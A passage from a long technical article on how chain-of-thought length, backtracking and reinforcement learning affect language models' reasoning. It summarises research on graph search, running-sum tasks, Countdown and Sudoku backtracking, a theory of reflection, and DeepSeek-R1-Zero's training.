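| 3 | 1/48 | 143 | 1/6 | 17 |
| 4 | 1/192 | 574 | 1/12 | 35 |
| 5 | 1/768 | 2,300 | 1/24 | 71 |

A shortest route through Bridge(5) has 16 vertices, so 2,300 attempts would list about 37,000 vertices in total. A DFS chain lists at most 51, because only 51 vertices are connected to s. The long chain is only about three times as long as a short one, but that is long enough to continue after a wrong turn.

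On Bridge(3), accuracy with repeated sampling rose about as these odds predict. On Bridge(5), the Path model scored 11.16%, above the predicted 4.2%, because it sometimes returned from a dead end, although no chain in its training data did so. The Shortest-Path model almost never recovered from dead ends. Further training the Path model on its own successes made its chains longer.

The experiment compares models with different training, so the length of the chain isn't the only difference between them. But Mirtaheri and colleagues also cut off all three models' chains at various lengths, and the DFS model was at least as accurate as the others at every length. They also trained two-layer models, which failed on larger graphs when they learned to list visited vertices but succeeded when they also wrote down each step back from a dead end. With fewer layers, the model apparently had to write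 out more of the calculation.

Large language models gave similar results. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using 32 random labellings of a bridge graph with two sections. They stopped the chains at different points, made the models answer, and took majority votes among up to 64 chains. All three models needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did clearly better than guessing, and until then voting hardly helped. This threshold partly reflects the models' writing style, because they used many of those tokens to describe their general approach before they started on the graph.

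### Long tasks made of easy steps

Graph problems require a model to search for the right path. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a task that needs no search, so it measures only whether models can carry out a long plan. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. The model then receives one or more words per turn and has to keep a running total of their numbers.

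If every step is right with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

When the probability p of getting each step right is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given reliability. Requiring higher reliability lowers that number. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22.

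In the experiments, models that answered without a chain became less accurate over many turns, partly because their own earlier mistakes were still in the text. Inserting more wrong totals into the history lowered accuracy at the hundredth turn further, even for very large models. Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't have this problem, possibly because the chains from earlier turns were no longer in their input.

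The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without a chain. With a chain, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

At each turn, the researchers had Gemma3 12B, an open Google model, produce enough direct answers to match the number of tokens in its usual chain of thought, then took a majority vote. With two words per turn, voting was slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than the chain. This is probably because models without a chain rarely got the total right even for two words, so the correct answer was unlikely to win the vote. Voting worked in the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment because the models got nearly every individual move right, and the system still made the moves in sequence.

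Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so this task isn't serial in theory. The researchers therefore repeated the single-turn test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably fall outside TC⁰ when the list is long. Without a chain, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. A list that short doesn't test the theory, because fixed-depth circuits can multiply any fixed number of matrices. In both tests, the models fell far short of what one forward pass could compute in principle.

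### Limits of the theory

The theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, but every real problem has a fixed size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that a transformer with 32 layers could solve connectivity in a single pass for graphs of up to 128 vertices, and one with 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. Each extra set of layers can double the length of the paths the model can check. A complete Bridge(5) problem has 102 vertices, so in principle a 32-layer model needs no chain to solve it. But without a chain, the large models that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested did no better than guessing, even on a smaller graph.

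This also means the vertex query model underestimates what transformers can do in principle. The two-path theorem requires a number of queries proportional to the path's length, while a transformer with enough layers could follow the whole path in one pass. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct theoretical backing and is supported instead by the experiments, in which trained transformers seemed unable to look ahead at a junction.

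Some experimental models add depth without writing text, by repeating a block of layers or feeding a hidden vector back in place of a token. He et al. show that the TC⁰ limit still applies if the number of repetitions is fixed, but not if it grows with the size of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This finding is compatible with the theory, because a model with many layers can do a fair amount of serial work in each pass.

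Many serial problems also have easy cases. As Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out, a parallel method may solve most of the examples found in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems that require exponentially many steps, a longer chain isn't enough either, because the total computation is too large.

The paper by Mirtaheri and colleagues is inconsistent about whether to lengthen a chain that is already long enough to beat guessing or to sample more chains. It reports that for the small DFS model on Bridge(5), one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. But its discussion concludes that parallel sampling becomes the better use of computation once chains are long enough, because lengthening them further brings diminishing returns. Measuring computation in tokens may explain part of the discrepancy. Each new token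 takes more computation in a long chain than in a short one, because the model attends to more earlier text, so the long chain uses more computation for the same number of tokens. The best point at which to stop extending one chain and start another probably depends on the problem and the model.

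## Backtracking and error correction inside one chain

On bridge graphs, a long chain beats short ones because it can continue after a wrong turn. To do that, the model must recognise that a path has failed, return to an earlier point and try another, all within the text it is writing.

### Writing a search out as text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, taught a language model to do this by training it on written-out searches, dead ends included. Their test was Countdown. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in the same format, where the solver has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5:

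1. Multiply 2 by 5 to get 10, which leaves 3 and 10. The 3 still has to be used, and both 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 miss the target. Go back to the start.
2. Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These make 11 or 1. Go back again.
3. Add 2 and 3 to get 5, which leaves 5 and 5. These make 10.

A model trained only on finished solutions would see nothing but the third step.

Gandhi and colleagues used twelve simple search strategies to generate searches for 500,000 problems, and about 57% of the searches found a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained on all the searches, including the failures, solved 51.27% of new problems. An identical model trained instead on the best solution to every problem solved 25.73%, although it had seen more correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models trained on searches solved 36% of previously unsolved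 problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

The comparison favours the searching model because it could write thousands of tokens, while the other model wrote one short solution. Several short solutions using the same total computation might have done just as well.

Reasoning models backtrack less formally. A chain may contain "Wait, let me check", followed by a repeated calculation and sometimes a new approach. Such phrases are weak evidence that backtracking is working. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of each chain spent on checking, restating or undoing earlier work, across ten reasoning models. Among chains for the same question, those with a larger share were usually less accurate. A chain that is already going wrong probably prompts more checking, so the correlation alone doesn't show that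 checking reduces accuracy.

### Backtracking against fresh attempts

Qin and colleagues made the comparison at equal computation. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, a backtracking model learned from depth-first searches written out in full, and a direct model learned only from the correct solutions those searches had found. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote many short solutions in parallel.

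They measured computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, because counting tokens flatters long chains. Their estimate for a chain of T tokens is

$$L\left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model and c is the fixed cost of a token in each layer. The second term is the cost of attending to earlier text, and it grows with the square of the length. For the Countdown model, one chain of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 46 chains of 128 tokens, though it contains only as many tokens as 32 of them.

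Parallel sampling won on Countdown and backtracking won on Sudoku, at every budget tested:

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Better method at equal FLOPs | Parallel sampling | Backtracking |
| Decisions in a solution | 3 | 50–60 |
| Problems solved by the search that supplied the training data | 57% | about 98% |
| Effect of a larger model on backtracking | No improvement | Improvement |

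The researchers scored the direct model by coverage, which amounts to giving it a perfect verifier. That is reasonable for these games because checking a solution is trivial. But on Countdown, a majority vote did about as well as a single sample, so the advantage of parallel sampling wouldn't carry over to a similar task that lacks a good verifier.

### Why the games gave opposite results

One explanation is that the backtracking model learned an inefficient search strategy from its training data. Qin and colleagues counted the wrong endings each Countdown model reached before it found a solution. The backtracking model's count correlated with that of the depth-first search it was trained to imitate. The direct model, which was not trained on that search, solved most of its problems in fewer than ten attempts.

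Copying its training searches also limits how much a model gains from size. In tests with 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model improved with size on Countdown, but the backtracking model was already close to the 57% that its training searches achieved. Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but it still did not overtake the direct model.

The written searches were also too wordy. The researchers suspected that a model could work out the last step of a Countdown line without writing it down, so they trained another version on searches that omitted this step. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. The paper says the new version solved everything the original did and more, but its counts include 19 problems that only the original solved.

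Qin and colleagues attribute backtracking's better performance on Sudoku, which neither habit explains, to the depth of the search. They tested this idea by making Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower.

In "stacked" Countdown, the player gets eight numbers and a target. The first four numbers must make the fifth, and the remaining numbers must then make the target. In this version, the direct model's lead shrank sharply, and the backtracking model overtook it at some budgets. The easier Sudoku puzzles had about 30 given digits instead of about 20. On these, the backtracking model's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, while the results for the 17-million-parameter models were unclear.

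Depth may matter because a chain can finish one stage before it starts the next. If a sample solves one Countdown stage 20% of the time, it solves two in a row 4% of the time, so independent sampling needs 25 attempts on average. A chain that works through the stages in order needs about five attempts at each, or ten in all. But the stacked game also states the intermediate goal, so the model can check whether it has finished the first stage. Part of the change may therefore come from that checkpoint rather than from depth itself.

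### What reinforcement learning changed

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the same problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones.

The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, up from 51%, while the search it had originally copied solved 57%. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like that search's, so it had apparently learned a better way to search.

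In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the direct model much better at solving a problem in one attempt, with a success rate just over 40%. The problems it now solved in one attempt were ones it could previously solve within 64 samples. But its samples became so alike that drawing more of them no longer helped much, while the backtracking model could still explore within its single chain.

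Results from a toy model on one puzzle are limited evidence of what large models can discover. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an early assessment of in-context search, concluded that the method could make searching much more efficient, but found only weak evidence that it let models solve new kinds of problems. The paper also noted that majority voting could still perform better at high token limits, though it required more compute.

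### A theory of useful reflection

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, ask how many attempts a chain needs when each one can learn from the last. Their theory has three parts:

- **A prior.** Before any feedback, the base model gives each possible next step some probability.
- **Reflection.** After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong. Ideally this is the earliest wrong step, the first one after which no correct solution is possible.
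- **Down-weighting.** Each mark makes the model less likely to take that step again from the same point.

If $\ell_0(a)$ is the original score of step a after a given partial solution, and the model has marked that step n(a) times, its new score is

$$\ell(a) = \ell_0(a) - \eta\,n(a).$$

The constant η controls how strongly the model responds to each mark. The model converts step scores to probabilities the same way it converts token scores, so each mark multiplies the step's weight by $e^{-\eta}$.

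Suppose a problem has three steps with two options at each, and only one of the eight paths is correct. The base model chooses the wrong first step, A, 90% of the time and the right one, B, 10%. After B, it has an even chance of getting each of the other two steps right. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

Let each mark cut a step's weight to a third, which means that η is about 1.1. A and B start with weights of 9 and 1:

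| Marks on A | Weight of A | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 1/9 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the first four attempts all go through A, and the model marks A each time. The fifth goes through B but takes the wrong second step. The sixth gets the second step right but the third wrong. The model marks each of these two mistakes once, which raises the chance of choosing correctly at each step from 50% to 75%. The seventh attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 51%. If the attempts were independent, the seventh would still have only a 2.5% chance of success.

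Theorem 4.3 generalises this. Let a solution have at most n steps with at most W options at each. From any correct partial solution, the base model takes a correct next step with probability at least γ. Once the same earliest mistake has appeared in $m_r$ failed attempts, reflection identifies it with probability at least $p_r$. For a problem with one correct path, the model then finds it with probability at least 1 − δ within about

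$$\frac{nW\,\ln(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r} \;+\; nW\,m_r \;+\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_r^{2}}$$

attempts, leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors.

The proof relies mainly on counting the steps by which an incorrect attempt can leave the correct path. There are at most nW such steps, and each needs only a limited number of marks before the model almost never takes it. Once the model has suppressed them all, only the correct path remains. Doubling the number of steps in the correct path therefore roughly doubles the bound, whereas it squares the number of independent samples needed when each step has a fixed chance of being right.

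### When reflection doesn't help

If reflection can only find errors in the third step of the small tree, the model marks the ending after a failed attempt through A. That ending becomes less likely than the one beside it, but the choice between A and B stays at 90 to 10.

Proposition 4.1 states the general result for a solution of $n$ steps. Suppose that reflection marks only steps in the second half until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, and that every wrong partial solution in the first half can continue in at least two ways. Then the chance of a correct first step does not change during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or 32,768 for a thirty-step solution.

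Between these extremes, Wolf and colleagues' bound grows quickly with the delay. If reflection finds an error up to Δ steps late, the first term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^Δ. With ten options per step (W = 10), a delay of two steps multiplies that term by 111. Occasional false alarms increase the bound less. If the model wrongly marks each correct step as an error at most d times, the bound grows only in proportion to d.

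Under Proposition 4.2, the model's chance of success falls if it raises the score of a wrong step that follows a correct partial solution. Tripling A's weight in the example would cut the chance of choosing B from 10% to 3.6%, and the chance of solving the problem from 2.5% to 0.9%. Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating wrong steps is safer than reinforcing apparently right ones. The proposition is narrower than this conclusion because it covers only raising the score of a wrong step, and marking a correct step as wrong also does harm.

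The theorem's bound covers the number of attempts but not their length. In a real chain, earlier attempts remain in the input, so each new one takes more computation than the last, and the text may reach the model's length limit before the search is over. A problem with thirty steps and ten options per step has 300 steps to consider before the other factors in the bound are included.

### Tests on real models

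Wolf and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct could find the earliest mistake in a worked solution. They wrote arithmetic chains and solutions to equations, put one wrong calculation in each, and carried its effects through the later steps. The model often identified the exact step but sometimes chose a later one.

This task is easier than the one the theory requires. A wrong multiplication is visible in the written step, but a step can also be valid and not lead to a solution. In the Countdown example, 2 × 5 = 10 is correct arithmetic but the wrong first move. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find mistakes of that kind.

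Wolf and colleagues studied small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using problems from AIME 2025. They cut each chain off at intervals of about a thousand tokens, had the model answer 100 times from each point, and recorded how often it was right. This rate generally rose, with some reversals, in chains that eventually succeeded, while in failed chains it fluctuated but stayed low. Sorting chains by their outcome makes some of this difference inevitable, because a successful chain contains the right answer by the end.

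The chance of success usually changed little between one "Wait" and the next. It sometimes fell, and in a few cases it rose a great deal. In another test, the researchers repeatedly made the model answer and then added "Wait" to start another round of reflection. In some chains, the chance of success rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in others it stayed the same or fell. A typical "Wait" therefore has little effect, and much of the benefit comes from a small number of successful corrections.

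### Loops and abandoned solutions

The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Real models do. Wolf and colleagues looked at AIME 2025 chains that failed to reach a correct solution, and counted how many repeatedly returned to a rejected line:

| Model trained on R1's outputs | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
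| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable ones, and this randomness seems to help a chain escape a loop. Larger models looped less. The table covers only failed chains, so it doesn't show how often chains loop and still succeed, or how many failures the loops caused.

Re-deriving an earlier step is less damaging than resuming a line of reasoning the model has already rejected. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of long chains to locate their failures, found that this kind of repetition mostly wasted tokens and harmed the answer less than other faults did.

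Models also abandon good ideas. *ARBOR* reports that models returned to 20% to 70% of the branches they had dropped, depending on the task. Leaving a branch too early usually wasted tokens but did not prevent a correct answer, since the model either came back or found another route. Abandoning a finished solution did more harm. Between a sixth and a third of failing chains contained a complete correct solution, but the model then tried something else, rarely returned, and in most cases gave a wrong answer or ran out of budget.

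### Deleting failed branches

A system can avoid some of these problems by removing a failed branch from the model's input. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua proposed this in 2025 in a method called the Diligent Learner. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), the theory requires the model to propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability and, when a branch fails, to return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible.

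The model has to choose that point well, because going back one step isn't enough if the mistake came five steps earlier, and going back to the beginning discards the correct steps before it. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, the model also has to find this point, but it leaves the failed text in place and lowers the probability of repeating it.

Beresnev and colleagues turned the Diligent Learner into a training system called Pyligent. The model can add a step, give the final answer, or backtrack to a numbered earlier step. When it backtracks, a program deletes everything after that step. Training starts with correct solutions. The model then explores from partial solutions while an exact checker labels the results, and the model learns from both successful and failed branches.

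Their cleanest test is a hidden graph. The model sees only the moves available from its current position, so it may discover a dead end several moves after the choice that led there. They also used small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles and Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks:

| Task | Trained on correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
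| Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

On the hidden graphs, 48% of Pyligent's backtracks went to exactly the right point. The model trained on correct solutions rarely backtracked at all.

Backtracking explains less of the gain on Blocksworld. Across three runs, Pyligent solved nearly 700 tasks that the other model didn't, and backtracking helped in only a little over 11% of them. The rest of the gain presumably came from the greater variety of partial solutions in its training. On Sudoku, tripling the amount of training on failed branches made Pyligent's backtracks more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

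Deleting a failed branch allows the model to make the same mistake again. Pyligent therefore replaces the branch with a short note on what the model tried and why it failed. On the mixed Sudoku puzzles, versions with these notes did notably better than versions without them.

### How much of a failure to keep

Failed attempts that remain in a reasoning chain can mislead the model. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each chain into a graph and mark the abandoned steps. For all ten models, the share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than the chain's length or the amount of checking did. Removing failed branches from chains that had gone wrong raised accuracy substantially. The researchers infer that a mistake still influences a model's reasoning after the model backtracks from it.

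*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in transformers with about 6 million parameters. The main task was 3-SAT, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that at least one condition in every group of three holds. An outside program worked out the consequences of each choice and recorded the current state, including any contradiction. The model only had to choose the next variable and value, or backtrack.

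The right decision depends only on the current state, however the search got there. Yet an ordinary model given the same state after two different histories chose the same action only 71% of the time. A version trained with a mask that let each decision use only the original problem and the current state chose the same action every time.

| Problems solved | History left in the input | Only the current state in the input |
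|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Model trained with the mask | 28.9% | 93.4% |

The left-hand column is weak evidence for the mask, because the ordinary model's score varied by about 11 points between training runs. Phua and colleagues attribute the masked model's low score in that column to the growing text, which pushed decisions into positions beyond those the model had seen in training.

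Simply deleting a model's history at test time can make it fail. The ordinary model had learned to rely on that history and solved only 4.8% without it. An ordinary model trained on 100,000 single states, with no history, solved 93%. The researchers suggest clearing and rebuilding the input of large pre-trained models at each step, but they haven't tested this.

A second problem their work identifies is that the facts needed for a decision may be scattered through a long text. To know when a fork is exhausted, a model has to recall every branch it has tried. If it recalls each one correctly 99% of the time, it gets all of them right 96% of the time with four branches but only 53% with 64. Restating the list of tried branches at the current step fixes this.

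Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, separated the branches of a search in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Their model lists several next steps at once and labels each as promising, a dead end or the goal. A program then copies the promising ones into separate inputs, so this is a tree search, although the model does the labelling itself. Each branch has access to its own earlier steps and to the options listed before it at each fork, but not to what happened further down the other branches. The team compared this with training the same model on solutions alone, and on whole searches written as one text:

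| Task | Solutions only | Search as one text | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Finding a path on a grid | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| The same on larger grids than in training | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The separate branches also let the model stop without an answer on 97 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles that had no solution, while the model that wrote its search as one text almost always gave a false solution. Kim and colleagues didn't match the two methods' FLOPs, so some of the advantage may come from exploring more options. On GSM8K, though, their method also took less time than writing the search as one text.

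The systems that did best still kept some record of failure. Pyligent keeps notes on what went wrong, the 3-SAT states list the alternatives already tried, and a branch in Kim and colleagues' system includes the earlier options at its fork. Wolf and colleagues' theory also needs no more than this, because its update uses only which step the model marked and how often. But all of these records depend on knowing the current state. A Sudoku grid contains everything the solver needs, but a failed proof attempt may include a useful lemma that a short note would leave out.

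## How training produces long chains

Pyligent learned to backtrack because its designers gave it a backtrack command and trained it on labelled dead ends. DeepSeek did neither with R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's chains still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and came to include checks and second attempts.

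### Rewarding only the answer

Each step of the training, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate chains for the same question, at a temperature of 1.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code. Leaving the format aside, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each chain did than the rest of its group.
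4. It adjusts the model so that the better chains become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The third step uses a score called the advantage. If chain i has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 chains. If four of them are correct, each correct chain gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from.

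The reward doesn't depend on length, but chains get longer if longer ones succeed more often. Suppose that 10% of a model's chains include a check of the result. Chains with a check are right 60% of the time and average 500 tokens, while the others are right 20% of the time and average 300. In a simplified version of the training, the model learns to imitate its own correct chains and then starts again:

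| Rounds of training | Chains with a check | Chains that are correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 24% | 320 tokens |
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 350 tokens |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 400 tokens |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 450 tokens |
| 4 | 90% | 56% | 480 tokens |

Checking spreads because it is three times as common among the correct chains, which training reinforces, as among all the chains sampled. Nobody has to label a check or show the model how to write one, but the model must already check its work occasionally.

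The same process also reinforces habits that don't help. The same advantage applies to the whole chain, so a pointless "Wait" in a successful chain gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This may be one reason R1 still reasons for too long about some simple questions, a fault DeepSeek acknowledges.

Learning from right-or-wrong results is also slow, because each result carries at most one bit of information, however long the chain. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that chains in the o1 period ran to more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. As training lengthens the chains, each bit requires more computation.

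The finished model can answer with a single chain because much of the exploration took place during training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 16 chains per question, or about 5.3 million chains in all. The chains were independent attempts rather than branches of a tree, and the model kept what it learned from them.

### The growth of R1-Zero's chains

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its average chain grew steadily longer. Both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a chain from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Presumably some chains had been cut off before they reached an answer.

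The gains were largest on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their use rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But the surge came at about the same time as the higher length limit, which may explain part of it. A word count also can't show whether the checks found any mistakes.

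R1-Zero's base model, the model before reinforcement learning, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says that it didn't deliberately include text written by other models, but that some web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says this broad exposure to reasoning let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from.

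### Self-training on graphs

Mirtaheri and colleagues observed the same growth in a setting where they knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand. They began with their Path model, whose training data contained no dead ends. The model occasionally recovered from a dead end and reached the destination, so some of its correct chains were longer than any in its training data.

In each round of further training, the model attempted 500,000 graphs. A program kept the chains that passed its check, and the model trained on those for another 20 passes through the data. After four rounds, the share of verified chains on Bridge(3), the graph with three sections, rose from 21.16% to 92.02%. The chains grew longer as the rounds went on, and the model became more accurate at every length limit.

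A model that chose at random at each junction and never recovered would succeed on Bridge(3) one time in six, or 16.7%. The Path model's 21.16% is 4.5 points higher, so perhaps a fifth of its correct chains included a recovery at the start, a small share but enough for training to build on.

Mirtaheri and colleagues attribute the growth in chain length to the limits of what a small transformer can compute. The original strategy required the model to look ahead at each junction, which it couldn't do. Exploring a path and backtracking takes more tokens, but each step is simple. Training on successful chains moved the model towards the longer strategy because it could carry that one out.

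The experiment's advantage over R1-Zero's training was that the program checked the path as well as the answer. Because there were only two possible destinations, rewarding the answer alone would have reinforced many lucky guesses. Guessing is much less of a problem on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but a chain with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer and earn a reward.

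### Did o1 search while it answered?

Before DeepSeek published its method, outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had built o1. Many thought a program was searching over possible steps while the model answered. Before o1 launched, people had talked about self-play in an OpenAI project called Q\* and about a team there working on search.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Tulu 3, at first took this view. Lambert thought that OpenAI rewarded individual steps during training, and that when o1 answered, a verifier chose each next step from several candidates. This is a tree search that looks only one step ahead.

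Lambert argued the opposite in December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. On this view, o1 wrote one long chain, and all the search had taken place during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubted that a language model could reliably produce one step at a time while a program branched and checked each one, because language doesn't divide neatly into steps. When reinforcement learning was left running for unusually long during Tulu 3's development, the model had also produced repeated phrases like "wait, let me check that", without any tree search.

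The main evidence for search had been OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute, which seemed to imply that OpenAI could set the amount of computation, for instance by widening a tree. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the same chart without that control, by sampling many chains for every question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's average accuracy. Each group would need enough chains from every question, because otherwise the long chains would come mostly from hard questions.

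OpenAI's description of o1 fitted a single chain. OpenAI said the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when one isn't working. A reader commenting on Lambert's post added that OpenAI had called o1 a model rather than a system, and that each published example read as one continuous line of reasoning. The reader also suggested that OpenAI might have combined search with single chains by searching during training, rewriting the results as chains that turn from a worse answer to a better one, and training o1 on those.

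DeepSeek-R1 then showed that a model could match o1 without using tree search to answer questions. DeepSeek had tried to build a tree search and failed. With one chain per question, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%, and 97.3% on MATH500 against 96.4%. R1 did train on some example chains, mainly to make its writing readable, but an early version trained on them scored only 59% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 74%.

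R1 removes the main reason for supposing that o1 needed a search program, though it doesn't prove what OpenAI did. Lambert also guessed that OpenAI had a second model find the mistakes in failed chains and write better continuations. R1-Zero improved without such help, which makes this guess unnecessary too.

Lambert expected OpenAI to eventually develop direct control over the length of its chains. By July 2026, the GPT-5.6 models came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings, according to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026).

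### New abilities or better odds

In the example with the checks, training only changed how often the model did something it already did. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that this is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in general. They compared the coverage of models before and after such training. The trained models had higher coverage with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with many samples.

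It may seem odd that a model could lose solutions by training on correct answers. A made-up test with two problems shows how it can happen:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Coverage with 1 sample | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Coverage with 256 samples | 96% | 51% |

In 85% of groups, the base model fails all 16 attempts at problem B, and it learns nothing from those groups. Training on problems like A also makes its chains more alike, which can suppress the unusual approach that B requires.

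The self-training result on graphs fits this account, despite the large gain. If the original Path model succeeded independently in 21.16% of attempts, eleven attempts would include at least one verified chain about 93% of the time. After four rounds of training, the model was therefore about as accurate in one attempt as the original would have been in eleven.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that coverage includes the base model's lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues made this argument later in 2025 and counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were sound. They found that the trained models stayed ahead by that measure at every number of samples they tested. The objection is strongest for mathematical problems with short numerical answers and weaker for programming, where passing a good set of tests by luck is unlikely.

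Another reply is that the training had been too short. In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many samples they drew. The small Countdown model that learned to backtrack also went well beyond the searches it had copied, but the model trained on direct solutions mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve.

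The two sides may disagree more in their wording than in their findings. Suppose a solution needs five separate corrections, and the base model makes each one 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training raises each rate to 90%, the model will succeed about 59% of the time. The base model could already make every correction, but the whole solution was too rare to show up in an ordinary test of coverage or to be useful in practice. Training can reach such a solution gradually if easier problems allow it to reward the corrections one at a time.

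The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In November, the blogger nostalgebraist discussed Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's models accounted for the change. The progress of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, but later. Others attribute the later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development.

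A doubling in speed is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning gives only a small, one-off gain. But it doesn't settle the dispute over coverage, because a model that became more reliable at problems it could already solve would also score higher on the index. The distinction matters little to most users, who have no verifier to pick one good answer out of hundreds. It matters more for deciding what to train next, because rewarding final answers can't reinforce a useful step that the base model never produces. The model has to learn that step some other way, such as from a stronger model's chains.

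### Longer chains than in training

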